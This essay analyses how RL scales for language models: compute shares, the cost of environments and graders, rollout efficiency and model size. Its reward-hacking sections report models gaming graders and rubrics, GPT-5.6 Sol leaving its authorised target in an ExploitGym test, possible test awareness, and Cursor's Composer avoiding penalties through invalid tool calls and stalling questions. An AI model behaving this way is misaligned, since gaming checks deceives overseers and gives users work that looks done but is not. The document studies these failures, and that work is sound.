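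There is fairly good evidence that better pretraining makes RL more productive, but the shares of 20% to 28% are a much less reliable guide for a leading lab. The formula covers budgets up to 10²¹ FLOP, while the largest training runs were already above 10²⁶ in early 2025, at least 100,000 times as much. Even within chess, predictions were less accurate for the largest models. When the researchers predicted the results of the 680-million-weight models from the smaller ones, the typical error was 4.8 points, about three times as large as for the other sizes.

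The formula also assumes that the returns to RL follow a straight line. Shen and colleagues present this as an approximation to the early part of a curve like ScaleRL's, so it must eventually become inaccurate. If the returns to RL level off before the returns to pretraining do, RL's best share could start to fall.

Chess differs from language in ways that could move the share in either direction. Each position in a puzzle has one correct move that a program can check, whereas much useful work has no such test. The loss also fell faster with more data in chess than it does for text. The chess rollouts were at most 3,072 tokens long, while a software agent can write more than 100,000 before it receives a reward. The rising trend is more likely to carry over to language than the exact numbers, because in general pretraining has diminishing returns and stronger models learn more from RL.

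### Proofs of open problems

AI systems that began with human text proved open problems in mathematics in 2026, so training on human data evidently doesn't limit a model to what people already know. This counts against the strongest form of Silver and Sutton's argument, that a system must abandon human data to go beyond it. The result is compatible with their weaker claim that imitation alone is not enough, since these systems did more than imitate.

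We can't tell from a proof which stage of training made it possible. Mathematics suits repeated attempts unusually well, because a proof checker can reject thousands of failures and keep one success. Yue and colleagues found that base models did best under those conditions. A new proof could come from pretraining that put the right ideas within reach, from RL that made each of several hundred steps more reliable, or from a very large amount of inference compute. Most likely it needed all three, and then it makes little sense to assign each a share of the credit, because the effect of each depends on the others.

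The published comparisons of models before and after RL use exercises with known answers, so they can't show how much RL and pretraining each contributed to a new proof. A lab could learn more by returning to an open problem that its system had solved and giving the same tools and inference compute to two other versions of the model, one from before RL and one with the same RL but less pretraining. If the pre-RL version found the proof with 100 times as many attempts, RL would have saved compute. If it still failed after a million times as many, no lab could have found the proof without RL, and the distinction between sharpening existing abilities and discovering new ones would hardly matter.

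## The supply of training environments and reliable rewards

Pretraining uses text that people already wrote for other purposes, but someone has to build most RL tasks, and each task needs a reliable way to score attempts. If good tasks are slow or expensive to make, a lab could have enough compute for a much larger RL run but too few good tasks to use in it.

### What goes into a task

A task needs a starting state, a set of tools, a prompt and a grader. In one example from Barber and Denain, the starting state is a workbook of raw sales records, and the tools are the actions available in a copy of Excel. The prompt asks for a pivot table of revenue by region, and the grader compares the model's result with a reference solution.

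Any of these parts can be faulty. If some records lack a region, the task may have no correct answer. If the copied program can't sort a column, the model may learn to avoid sorting. If the prompt doesn't mention refunds, the grader may reject a sensible answer. If the grader checks only the grand total, the model can earn the reward by typing that number into a cell.

Some fields require more building of environments than others. One copy of Excel can serve hundreds of tasks, while a software repository often serves only one, because a snapshot of it is fairly easy to set up. Many mathematics problems need no environment at all, which is partly why labs began with them. Barber and Denain's interviewees now expect most growth in coding and office work, such as filing expense reports and updating customer records. One thought mathematics might be shrinking, and another said it transfers less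 well to other skills.

### Prices and compute budgets

Barber and Denain collected most of the following prices in early 2026. The price of a simple website copy comes from Kourabi and Patel, and the compute estimate from Mechanize.

| Item | Typical cost |
|---|---|
| One task | $200 to $2,000 |
| An unusually complex software task | Up to $20,000, but rarely |
| A copy of a simple website | About $20,000 |
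| A good copy of a complex product such as Slack | About $300,000 |
| Compute used on one task during RL | About $2,400 |

A lab can spread the cost of a website copy over many tasks and keep the copy for later models. Over 200 tasks, the simple copy adds $100 to the cost of each task and the Slack copy adds $1,500. Kourabi and Patel report that OpenAI has bought hundreds of website copies. At $20,000 each, 300 of them would cost $6 million, which is very little for a company of that size.

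Barber and Denain conclude that AI companies will spend far more on compute than on environments. Anthropic had discussed spending over $1 billion on environments in a year, while OpenAI was projected to spend about $19 billion on research and development compute in 2026. If the two companies' budgets are comparable, environments would take about a twentieth as much money as research compute.

Environments are a larger expense relative to RL spending alone. At the prices in the table, the task accounts for 8% to 45% of the combined cost of the task and its compute. If final training runs took a tenth of a $19 billion budget, as Denain and Wu estimated for OpenAI in 2024, a $1 billion environment budget would equal more than half the spending on those runs.

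Building tasks by hand could become a serious constraint if RL grew as much as its supporters expect. Mechanize thinks RL needs 10,000 years' worth of tasks to catch up with pretraining. If each task took a person eight hours, that would be about 11 million tasks, which would cost $2 billion to $22 billion at the usual prices. The actual cost could be much lower, because labs can reuse tasks and some vendors sell the same ones to several customers, though exclusive rights cost four to five times as much.

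Buying the least expensive tasks can also waste money. Suppose 30% of tasks sold at $200 are broken, compared with 5% of those sold at $1,000, and the lab spends $2,400 of compute on each task before learning whether it works. Each working task then costs the lab about $3,700 in total at the lower price and $3,600 at the higher one.

### Difficulty and quality control

A task is useful for training only while the model sometimes passes and sometimes fails. Several interviewees wanted a pass rate of at least 2 to 3%, or at least one success in 64 or 128 attempts. A model that passes 2% of the time has a 73% chance of succeeding at least once in 64 attempts, and a 92% chance in 128. A task with no successes could be too hard for now or impossible, so developers may pay another person to solve it without seeing the answer.

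Training tasks also become less useful as the model improves. One interviewee suggested dropping a task once the model passes it about 70% of the time. Tasks the model always failed at first may become useful by then, so a lab needs tasks of varying difficulty. Researchers also want tasks that share skills, since practice on one can help with the next.

The people who build environments said their main bottleneck is quality control at scale. They said experts are fairly easy to find but hard to manage. A lab or vendor has to keep contractors motivated, make sure they aren't just pasting in a language model's work, and check that each solution is right. One lab researcher said many website copies are useless because their makers generated them quickly with AI and left them full of bugs. A lab or vendor can spend more to hire more contractors, but it can't immediately get enough people who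 can check their work.

### Checking a result and repeating the attempt

Dwarkesh argues that a model needs both a grader and the ability to practise the same task many times from the same starting point, which he calls grindability. In June 2026 he gave the example of computer use, where progress had been slower than in coding or mathematics. It is easy to check whether an agent ordered the right item from an online shop, but Amazon would detect and block a thousand agents repeating the same purchase.

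He allows for other causes, since models see less good visual data in pretraining and screen recordings quickly fill their context. But access is also a problem. According to Barber and Denain, Amazon has sued the AI company Perplexity over its shopping agent and blocks most AI agents from its site. Kourabi and Patel report that Google has tightened limits on automated access to products such as Gmail, which makes them harder to copy. Google doesn't have this problem because it owns the products.

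Replaying a task does more than provide extra attempts. It holds everything else constant, so a difference in the result is more likely to come from what the agent did. Suppose an agent's new pricing method raises a shop's monthly profit by 1%, while profit varies by 10% from month to month for other reasons. To detect the improvement reliably, with a difference of two standard errors, the shop would need about

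2 × (2 × 10 / 1)² = 800 months

under each method. That is 67 years. In a simulator that repeated the same customers and the same weather, one comparison might be enough.

### Computer use after June 2026

Computer-use scores have risen quickly since Dwarkesh wrote. *OSWorld* tests agents on 369 tasks in real computer programs, each with a prepared starting state and an automatic check. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 86% on a verified version of the test in August, according to Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026).

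OSWorld 2.0 is much harder. Its 108 tasks take a skilled person a median of about 1.6 hours each, and the grader examines about 27 checkpoints per task, according to Epoch AI's *OSWorld 2.0*. A strict score counts only tasks on which the agent passes every checkpoint, while a partial score gives credit for each checkpoint passed. Snorkel AI's *OSWorld 2.0* (2026) reports that the best system in the paper introducing the test completed 20.6% of tasks.

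OpenAI's September announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports a partial score of 72.6% for the model on the tasks that work offline. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol scored 65.7% and took 75 minutes per task, compared with 40 for GPT-6 Astra. A leaderboard from Steel.dev lists Claude Fable 5.1 at 77.9% partial and 41.7% strict, though Anthropic changed some of the tasks and the grading. The agent company Simular reports 73% partial and 28% strict for its own system. Both pairs of scores imply that the agent earned about 62% of the available credit on tasks it did not finish. So agents usually complete much of a job even when they fail it, but employers can't yet rely on them to do the whole job.

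Dwarkesh expected this kind of progress once labs had enough good copies of websites and programs. OSWorld 2.0 uses 31 websites that the testers host, so it measures computer use in a form that labs can replay. The scores therefore fit his argument, but they also show that tasks that were hard to replay can become easier to replay. Computer use was hard to replay until developers built the copies, and better coding models should make further copies cheaper.

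### Businesses, trials and elections

A business or an election would be much harder for a lab to simulate. It could simulate voters, but the model would then learn what persuades the simulated voters. Cursor's engineers already see a mild version of this problem in programming. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues write that the user is much harder to simulate than the computer.

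A model can still practise much of the work inside a business, such as bookkeeping, contract review and customer email, on stored examples, and it may become very useful without ever running a company. OpenAI's announcement quotes the law-software company Harvey, which found Astra better at complex legal tasks, and the trading firm Jane Street, which saw improvement on its tests of trading intuition. These customers' impressions of a new product don't show that the model wins more cases or makes more money in the market, which are the outcomes Dwarkesh doubts a lab can train for directly.

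### When the grader can be fooled

Reward hacking occurs when a model earns a high reward without doing the task as intended. In a coding task, for example, the model might search the web for the published fix, or find it among later changes that the developer forgot to remove from the repository. Barber and Denain's interviewees named resistance to reward hacking as the most important quality of an environment. Builders said closing such loopholes takes many rounds of testing.

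Even a small gap matters when a task is hard. Let p be the probability that an attempt really succeeds, and e the probability that the grader passes an attempt that fails. The share of rewards that go to false passes is

e(1 − p) / (p + e(1 − p))

For a grader that wrongly passes 1% of failed attempts, this gives:

| Real success rate | Share of rewards that go to false passes |
|---|---|
| 50% | 1% |
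| 10% | 8% |
| 2% | 33% |
| 0.5% | 67% |

At the minimum pass rate that developers want, a third of the rewards would reinforce the wrong behaviour. RL would make the successful tricks more common, so that share could grow during training. A grader that works well enough on easy tasks may therefore be unusable on the hard tasks that labs need next.

OpenAI used ExploitGym to measure how often two of its models take a shortcut of this kind. In this test, models turn known software flaws into working attacks and prove success by retrieving a hidden string, or flag. According to the LessWrong post *OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious*, OpenAI put a second flag in the software that runs the test for some of the hardest problems. GPT-5.6 Sol went outside its authorised target in 48.2% of cases, and GPT-6 Astra did so in none.

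OpenAI designed the test to tempt Sol to cheat, so the 48% does not estimate how often it cheats in ordinary work. The zero is also an uncertain guide to behaviour elsewhere, according to the post, partly because a model may recognise that it is in a test. Still, the two results suggest that the same faulty environment can do much more damage with one model than with another. Barber and Denain report that models had become less prone to reward hacking over the previous year, though their interviewees still treated it as a top concern.

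### Rewards from real use

Silver and Sutton propose taking rewards from the real consequences of an agent's actions, so contractors would not have to write graders. The agent would also train in the same environment where it works.

Cursor has tried a limited form of this. It releases a version of its coding model Composer, collects billions of tokens of interaction with users, and turns their responses into rewards. It then updates the weights, checks the new version for regressions and releases it. The whole cycle takes about five hours. In a comparison between versions of Composer 1.5, the updated version's edits stayed in users' code 2.28% more often, and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages.

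These gains are small, but they are important evidence against a strict reading of Dwarkesh's argument. No user's request happens a thousand times from the same starting point, but Cursor can average over a huge number of different requests. Jackson and colleagues say the signal is noisy and progress requires large batches. It also helps that users usually respond within an hour. The shop in the earlier example could likewise get its answer in one month if 1,600 similar shops took part, half of them using the new pricing method. Elections for the same office are too rare and too different from one another for averaging to work well.

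Composer also found ways to game its users' responses. Cursor originally discarded any example with an invalid tool call, so the model learned to make one when it was likely to fail, which let it avoid a negative reward. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid calls as failures. Later, the model began to ask clarifying questions to put off risky edits, since it received no penalty for code it had not written. The rate of editing would have collapsed if Cursor had not noticed the trend and changed the reward.

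Jackson and colleagues argue that reward hacking is less likely to succeed in real use, because people trying to finish their work will object. That should hold for failures users notice quickly, but a program that works today and becomes difficult to maintain next year could still earn a good reward. Real-world signals are abundant, as Silver and Sutton say, but a developer still has to decide which ones to base rewards on and what to do when they are missing.

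### Grading work with no single right answer

A legal memo or a market analysis has no answer key, but experts can often tell a good one from a bad one. In OpenAI's GDPval test, which Kourabi and Patel describe, experts in 44 occupations compare a model's work with a human professional's and choose the better one. This is practical for a test but expensive for training. If a comparison took half an hour and the expert charged $100 an hour, scoring 64 attempts at one task would cost $3,200.

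Labs therefore ask experts to write a rubric once, and a model then applies it to every attempt. A rubric for a memo on ending a lease might give points for finding the notice period, calculating the last possible date and warning about the deposit. DeepSeek used this approach for general tasks in *DeepSeek-V3.2*, where a model graded each answer against a rubric written for that prompt. Kourabi and Patel report that people still write most rubrics, although some companies are trying to have models write them.

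Rubrics extend RL to much more work than answer keys can cover. But they break a judgment about the whole into a list of parts, and a model can learn to satisfy the list. It might mention every possible risk in the lease because the grader gives points for warnings and doesn't deduct any for burying the important one. The grading model also has its own weaknesses, as when one gave full marks to Karpathy's string of nonsense. Adding items to the rubric helps against such tricks, but only after someone has found them.

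The same problem affects coding. One researcher told Barber and Denain that many solutions can pass the unit tests, but some make better engineering choices than others. If a lab rewards only passing the tests, training will produce working code but do little to encourage good design. A rubric can reward good design too, but the grader will be less reliable.

### Environments that models build

Automating task creation could relieve the shortage most directly. Software is the easiest field to automate because old repositories contain both problems and solutions. Kourabi and Patel describe SWE-rebench, a collection that began with 450,000 proposed code changes from public projects. A language model wrote installation instructions for each candidate. The pipeline then ran the tests before and after the original fix and kept only tasks that met the same conditions as the leap-year bug. After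 all the filtering, 21,336 tasks remained, fewer than one in 20.

SWE-smith avoids this low yield by creating new bugs. It asks a model to insert a subtle mistake or undo a past fix, removes loops and swaps conditions automatically, and combines small bugs into larger ones. It keeps the bugs that make an existing test fail. This can produce many tasks from one repository, but it favours bugs that the project's tests already detect. Private repositories are still valuable, and Kourabi and Patel believe some buyers have acquired failed startups for their code.

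Cursor uses an older Composer model to prepare repositories for training the next one, as Jain, Warner and Zhai explain in *Bootstrapping Composer with autoinstall*. One agent reads the project, proposes ten commands that should work once everything is installed, and describes the output they should produce. A second agent receives three of those commands and tries to make them run. If the results don't match the expected output after five tries, Cursor discards the environment.

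The second agent often has to improvise, and may create missing files, placeholder images, fake database tables or stand-ins for outside services. On a large blockchain project, it got a sample application running by inventing a user to log in. Such substitutes make many more repositories usable, but they also make the environment less like the software's real conditions. The method prepares only the starting state, so a developer still needs a task and a grader.

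DeepSeek automated all of these parts for V3.2's general tool-use tasks. Given a category such as travel planning, an agent collected data from the internet and stored it in a database. It wrote tools for looking up that data, then proposed a simple task and wrote one program to solve it and another to check the answer. The solving program could reach the data only through the tools. Once the answer passed the check, the agent made the task harder and updated both programs, adding new tools when needed.

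One finished task asks for a three-day trip from Hangzhou that doesn't repeat a city, hotel, restaurant or attraction. The second day's budget for meals and tickets depends on the hotel's price. A program can easily check a proposed itinerary, but finding a valid one means searching many combinations. On a sample of 50 tasks, DeepSeek's earlier V3.2-Exp succeeded 12% of the time and GPT-5 succeeded 62% of the time.

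DeepSeek kept only tasks that V3.2 solved at least once in 100 attempts, which left 1,827 environments with 4,417 tasks. At the prices Barber and Denain report, that many tasks would have cost $0.9 million to $8.8 million. DeepSeek doesn't say how much it spent generating them. The generated tasks made up about 5% of its roughly 85,000 agent tasks, and most of the rest used real search engines and coding tools.

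The filter removes impossible tasks and some that are just too hard for the current model, but it doesn't remove tasks with a weak checker. If the checking program doesn't test whether a restaurant is in the right city, for example, the model will pass more easily and the task will stay. The same agent also writes the task, the solution and the check, so all three can share a misunderstanding and still agree with each other. Automation can therefore make environments plentiful before it makes them reliable, and the shortage is then of auditors rather than environments.

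### Does practice transfer to new environments?

A lab needs far fewer environments if training in some of them improves performance in others. DeepSeek tested this by applying RL to a supervised fine-tuned V3.2 only on the synthetic general tasks, without long reasoning. The model improved substantially on three tests with unfamiliar tools. V3.2-Exp, whose RL had covered only search and code, did not improve on those tests.

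This suggests that varied practice with tools transfers to unfamiliar tools, while practice in search and code alone may not. The comparison isn't perfectly matched, because V3.2-Exp was an earlier model with its own training history. DeepSeek also didn't vary the number of environments, so the experiment doesn't show whether 20,000 would produce much broader skills than 1,827. The result is far from an answer to Dwarkesh's question about what would happen if labs spent a trillion dollars on environments instead of billions. It is consistent with the weak transfer from mathematics that Tan and colleagues found.

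ARC-AGI-3 tests adaptation to new environments more directly. An agent enters an unfamiliar turn-based game without instructions and has to work out the rules and the goal. When the test came out in late March 2026, leading models did very badly. The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors* reports that GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 both stayed below 1%. Scores then rose rapidly:

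| Model | Period in 2026 | Standard setup | Adapted setup |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 | Spring | Under 1% | Not reported |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | 7.8% | 38.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November | 70.3% | 100% |

The Sol figures come from The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, and the GPT-6 Astra figures come from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. Faisal (2026) reports GPT-6.2 Astra's perfect score in *ARC Prize 2026*, and Zvi Mowshowitz quotes ARC Prize's standard score for the same model in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026).

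The setup makes a large difference even when the model's weights stay the same. In the standard setup, a model carries forward only the notes it writes. OpenAI's adapted setup also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long histories. Nvidia raised Claude Opus 5's score from about 30% to 100% by adding more elaborate memory and tools, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra as Brockman Says the ‘AGI Era’ Has Arrived*.

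Much of the rise from under 1% to 70.3% on the standard setup must come from the models themselves. But the rise doesn't show how much RL contributed, because OpenAI credits GPT-6 Astra to work on pretraining, RL and alignment together. Some of the games are also public, so a lab could build similar ones for training. A clean test would train copies of one base model with RL in different numbers of unrelated environments and compare the results on new games.

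Results on ARC-AGI-3 weaken one argument against training in simulators. Models need a huge number of attempts during training, and ARC Prize had expected that they would also need more actions than people in an unfamiliar game. In the adapted setup, GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the median successful human player on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. It quickly turned the game's objects and rules into a compact notation that it could plan with. A model that learns slowly in training can therefore learn quickly in use, as RL optimists predicted.

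But ARC Prize points out that these games follow fixed rules and have definite goals. An agent can try a move, see what it does, and expect the same result next time. A political candidate who tries a new speech learns much less from the reaction, because the next audience will be different and the opponent may have changed tactics.

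## The cost of generating attempts

A lab with enough good tasks still has to generate each attempt before training a model on it. Generating these attempts, or rollouts, usually takes most of the time in an RL step, although it involves less arithmetic than updating the weights.

### The arithmetic of one group

Generating a token takes about 2N FLOPs, one multiplication and one addition for each of the N weights the model uses. Training on a token takes about 6N, because training processes the token (2N) and then works backwards to compute how each weight should change (4N). Many large models use only a small part of their weights on any one token, and N counts only these active weights.

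Suppose a model with 30 billion active weights makes 16 attempts at the leap-year bug, each 10,000 tokens long. For those 160,000 tokens, the costs are:

- generation: 2 × 30 billion × 160,000 ≈ 1.0 × 10¹⁶ FLOP
- training: 6 × 30 billion × 160,000 ≈ 2.9 × 10¹⁶ FLOP

The total compute is only a third more than for pretraining on the same number of tokens. If the lab discards a rollout without training on it, its tokens take a third as much compute as pretraining tokens. RL's disadvantages are that the 16 scores carry at most 16 bits and that chips generate text very inefficiently.

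Dwarkesh Podcast's *Reiner Pope*, a set of notes on a 2026 lecture by the head of the chip start-up MatX, explains why generation uses chips inefficiently. A modern chip can do about 300 operations in the time it takes to read one byte from memory. In pretraining, the text already exists, so the chip can read a weight once and apply it to thousands of tokens. During generation, the model writes each rollout one token at a time, so the chip can apply each weight it reads only to the rollouts it is generating simultaneously. By Pope's rule, a model that uses an eighth of its weights per token needs about 300 × 8 = 2,400 simultaneous rollouts to keep the chip's arithmetic units busy.

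*RollPacker* (2025) measured how long each part of a training step took for a 14-billion-weight model on 32 chips. Generating attempts took about 70% of the time, scoring them 5–13%, and updating the model 21–23%. Generation involves about a third as much arithmetic as the update but took three times as long, so the chips did useful arithmetic only about a tenth as fast during generation as during the update.

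### From FLOPs to chip time

A chip's utilisation is the fraction of its peak speed that goes into useful arithmetic. To estimate the cost of training runs, Denain and Wu assumed a utilisation of 0.15 to 0.35 for pretraining and 0.05 to 0.20 for RL. If f is RL's share of the FLOPs, its share of chip time is

(f / u_RL) / (f / u_RL + (1 − f) / u_pre)

where u_RL and u_pre are the two utilisations. The table uses the midpoints, 0.125 and 0.25, and then the most extreme combinations.

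| RL share of FLOPs | RL share of chip time at the midpoints | Full range |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10% | 4–27% |
| 20% | 33% | 16–64% |
| 50% | 67% | 43–88% |
| 80% | 89% | 75–97% |

These figures are illustrative because they use assumed utilisations, not measurements from any lab. The article's appendix gives a lower range for RL, 0.01 to 0.10. At the midpoint of that range, RL would take 82% of chip time to perform half the total FLOPs.

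The difference affects how to interpret claims such as xAI's that it ran RL on Grok 4 "at pretraining scale". At the midpoints in the table, if RL used as many FLOPs as pretraining, it would have taken two thirds of the total chip time. If the two stages took equal chip time, RL would have done a third of the total arithmetic.

A more recent model probably shows the same gap. The AI company Reflection reports in *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) that it generated over 100 million rollouts in four weeks of RL on 10,500 chips, or about 7 million chip-hours if all the chips ran throughout. Beam has 23.4 billion active weights, and Reflection pretrained it on 23.8 trillion tokens, which takes about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Pretraining would take 1.2 to 2.8 million chip-hours on chips with a peak of about 2.25 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, at Denain and Wu's utilisations for pretraining. RL therefore probably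 took several times as much chip time as pretraining.

RL may still have used fewer FLOPs than Beam's pretraining. With 100 million rollouts, at 8N FLOPs per token, RL would match pretraining only if rollouts averaged about 180,000 tokens. At 100,000 tokens, RL would account for 36% of the FLOPs, and its utilisation would be about 3%. Beam is good evidence that RL can take most of the chip time at a company that pretrains its own model, but whether RL also took most of the FLOPs depends on how long the rollouts were.

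### Why long tasks cost more

In synchronous training, the trainer waits for every rollout in the batch. Pope puts the time per token at about 20 milliseconds, roughly how long a chip takes to read its whole memory. Suppose 15 of the 16 attempts at the leap-year bug finish after 10,000 tokens, or 200 seconds. The last one searches the wrong part of the repository and takes 100,000 tokens, or 2,000 seconds. If each attempt has its own share of the hardware, the hardware is busy only 16% of the time on average.

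Real batches are often this uneven. Hu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *DORA*, report that the longest 1% of rollouts at the Chinese company Meituan were more than ten times as long as the median. According to *BatchGen* (2026), the last few rollouts took 30–80% of generation time and left at least half the chips idle. Jacob, Borjigin-Wang and colleagues (2026), in *TIDE*, found that synchronous training on two tasks and several kinds of hardware reached only 57–83% of the speed it could have reached with the chips fully used.

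More chips do little to shorten the wait for a rollout, because its tokens have to be generated one after another. Patel mentioned on the Dwarkesh Podcast that some companies sell a fast mode that generates text 2.5 times as quickly, but at six times the price. A lab could discard the slowest rollouts, but Hu and colleagues argue that these often contain the reasoning most worth learning from.

Agents add further delays. *JigsawRL* (2026) found that the AI chips sit idle while tools run on ordinary processors or remote services. If a test suite takes five minutes and the agent runs it 12 times, the rollout takes an hour longer. The output of every command also stays in the context, so the model attends to more text for each new token. The growing KV cache takes longer to read and leaves room for fewer rollouts on each chip.

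Long rollouts also reduce the number of updates a lab can make in a day. The table shows how long R1-Zero's 10,400 updates would take if each had to wait for one rollout of the given length. It excludes time spent on tools, scoring and the updates themselves.

| Longest rollout | Time to write it | Updates per day | Time for 10,400 updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 tokens | 3 minutes | 432 | 24 days |
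| 100,000 tokens | 33 minutes | 43 | 8 months |
| 1 million tokens | 5.6 hours | 4 | 6.6 years |

### Training without waiting

Some of this waste is avoidable even if every rollout in a step has to come from the current weights. Jacob and colleagues let idle chips start calculating updates from finished groups, but changed the weights only after the last rollout. They also moved the remaining rollouts onto fewer chips. Training ran up to 1.36 times as fast.

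Asynchronous training goes further by letting the model keep generating rollouts while the trainer updates the weights. DeepSeek now uses it for nearly all its RL, according to *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026). But some rollouts then come from older weights, so the trainer updates the model using attempts from a slightly different version of it. *WAR* (2026) adds that short rollouts finish first, so the early batches contain too many of them.

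DeepSeek tried three ways of deciding when to start new tasks. When it sent out extra tasks in whole batches, its training measurements fluctuated wildly. When it waited for a complete group to finish before starting a new task, the slowest rollout in each group delayed training. It now starts a new task once enough individual rollouts have finished, whichever groups they belong to. It also discards some of the short early rollouts and ignores tokens generated by weights that are too old. *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a similar treatment of old tokens, which preserves the usable part of a long rollout. *Single-Rollout Asynchronous Optimization for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) drops groups altogether, on the grounds that GRPO's comparisons are poorly suited to asynchronous training.

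Developers also have to choose which weights should finish a long rollout. Lecture slides from Stanford (2026) describe PipelineRL, a 2025 system that loads new weights in the middle of a rollout, so an older version of the model writes the beginning and a newer one writes the end. Cursor did this for Composer 2. Meituan instead keeps several versions running at once, so that a single version writes each rollout from start to finish. In tests, this made training up to 2.12 times as fast overall and generation up to 8.2 times as fast. In production, on thousands of chips, generation was up to 6.2 times as fast.

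The overall gain is much smaller than the gain in generation because the other stages still take time. If generation takes 70% of a step, making it 6.2 times as fast makes the whole step about 2.4 times as fast. Longer tasks can soon offset a gain of that size. *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute* (Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu, 2025) cites an Epoch AI estimate that rollouts grow fivefold a year. At that rate, growth would offset Meituan's 2.12-fold gain in less than six months.

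### Cheaper tokens

Developers have also reduced the compute and memory needed for each token. With a context of a million tokens, the larger *DeepSeek-V4* model needs 27% as many FLOPs per token as V3.2 and a tenth as much memory for its KV cache. In V4.1-Flash, lengthening the context from 4,000 to a million tokens raises the compute per generated token by only a quarter. Its main cache takes 890 bytes per token, compared with the 320 kilobytes that Patel quoted for Llama 3. The compute and memory needed for a growing context are therefore a much weaker objection to long rollouts than they were in 2025.

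V4.1-Flash also uses 16 billion weights to write a token, while the larger V4 model uses 49 billion. By the 2N rule, the same FLOPs generate about three times as many tokens. DeepSeek reports that the two base models have comparable knowledge, reasoning and coding ability. But V4.1-Flash has 552 billion weights in its main network, so by Pope's rule a lab would need about 10,000 simultaneous rollouts to use its chips fully. The saving in chip time may therefore be smaller than the saving in FLOPs.

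Cursor shortens the context by having Composer 2 pause during a long task to summarise its work and then continue from the summary. Cursor applies the final reward to the summaries as well, so RL favours summaries that keep what the model later needs. This method produced fewer errors than asking the model for a summary in a separate prompt, and used far fewer tokens.

FLOP counts leave out the computers that the agents act on. To train V4.1-Flash, DeepSeek needed millions of sandboxes, or isolated workspaces, running at once, and it raised the number one machine can hold from about 1,000 to more than 2,500. Cursor saves copies of unfinished workspaces because repeating a long rollout after a failure is expensive. A lab that wants longer and more realistic tasks has to expand this system along with its AI chips.

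### More problems or more attempts at each

A lab can divide its rollouts in different ways:

C = P × n × M

The total number of rollouts, C, is the number of problems in each update, P, times the number of attempts at each problem, n, times the number of updates, M. In *IsoCompute Playbook*, Cheng, Xie and colleagues (2026) used about 120,000 chip-hours to find the best way to divide C among P, n and M for three models with 4 to 8 billion weights.

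The best number of attempts per problem, n, rose with the budget and then levelled off. On mathematics problems that the base model solved 30–60% of the time, it stopped rising at about 512, and larger values up to 2,048 brought no gain. On problems the model solved at most about 6% of the time, the best n was smaller, because large groups used many attempts on problems that the model never solved. The number of problems per update mattered less. On the easier set, varying it changed the score by 1.9%, while varying n changed the score by 9.2%.

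The researchers think large groups help because training on one problem can undo progress on another. With more attempts at each problem, the model improved more evenly. The main effect of large groups was that the model more often got four out of four attempts right on the easier problems and solved harder ones it had not solved before.

Generating more attempts per problem is useful for long tasks, because a lab can generate the attempts in parallel but has to make updates in sequence. For the same total number of rollouts, going from 16 attempts per problem to 512 cuts the number of updates by a factor of 32. But too few updates also hurt performance, and the benefit of more attempts eventually levels off. The experiments used mathematics problems, so the best numbers could be quite different for agents.

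### What one task costs in compute

Erdil and colleagues, who work at Mechanize, estimate the compute for one task from 64 rollouts of 500,000 tokens, at $15 per million tokens:

64 × 0.5 × $15 = $480

If a lab uses the task in five training runs, the total cost is $2,400. This figure has been cited to argue that labs should pay more for good tasks.

Mechanize's estimate is probably too high for most tasks. It uses the price that xAI charged customers for Grok 4, which measures what a lab could have earned by selling the compute and may be far above the lab's own cost. It also uses a rollout length projected for 2026. At 100,000 tokens, which Mechanize considered typical in August 2025, the total would be $480. A blog post by the AI safety group Redwood Research, quoted by the commenter jsd on the AI Alignment Forum, gives lower figures of $0.10 to $1 for a long rollout, compared with Mechanize's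 $7.50, and $10 to $1,000 for a hard software task with 100 to 1,000 rollouts. At the lower end of that range, building the task would cost far more than attempting it.

### How RL changes the best model size

The compute needed to generate text also affects how large a model should be. Under the Chinchilla rule, the best model for a fixed pretraining compute budget is trained on about 20 tokens per weight. The rule doesn't account for the compute used to run the model afterwards, in RL or for customers.

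Suppose a lab pretrains a model with 100 billion active weights on 2 trillion tokens, as the rule recommends, using 1.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP. If the model then writes 200 trillion tokens for customers, that takes 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, over 30 times as much. Halving the model's size would save 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP on generation, enough to pretrain the smaller model on another 67 trillion tokens. RL rollouts strengthen the case for a smaller model because the lab has to generate those too.

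Pope applied this to estimate how many tokens the leading labs use. He assumed that a lab gets the best result when it spends about equally on pretraining, RL and serving customers. The number of active weights then cancels out, so he concluded that the three stages should use similar numbers of tokens. A calculation in the notes on the lecture gives RL about two thirds as many tokens as pretraining. Pope guessed that one model generates 50 million tokens a second for customers over two months, or roughly 200 trillion. If labs pretrain on a similar number, a model with 100 billion active weights is trained on about 100 times as much text as the Chinchilla rule recommends.

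By this reasoning, RL would take half the cost of training and about 40% of the tokens. But Pope assumed the equal split, which he described on the Dwarkesh Podcast as a rule of thumb with "big error bars". He added that labs know better than he does whether more RL is worthwhile. Equal spending is best only if the stages bring similar returns. In the chess experiments, RL's best share of the FLOPs was between 20% and 28%.

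His conclusion about size is more reliable, though larger models also gain more from each round of RL. Models such as Beam and V4.1-Flash, which store many weights but use few at a time, may be a good compromise.

### Experience that takes real time

A reader of Redwood Research's blog asked whether training an AI to do month-long jobs requires environments that last a month. For office work it probably doesn't, because agents such as GPT-6 Astra already work through computer tasks faster than people do, and a simulated customer can reply immediately. But more chips wouldn't shorten a drug trial that has to follow patients for a year.

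An agent that designs drugs could run 1,000 year-long trials at once, if it had enough money and patients. But in ten years it would get only ten rounds of results to learn from, and at one update per round, the 10,400 updates used to train R1-Zero would take 10,400 years. The agent could learn more from each trial by studying every patient's measurements as well as the final result, but each trial would still take a year.

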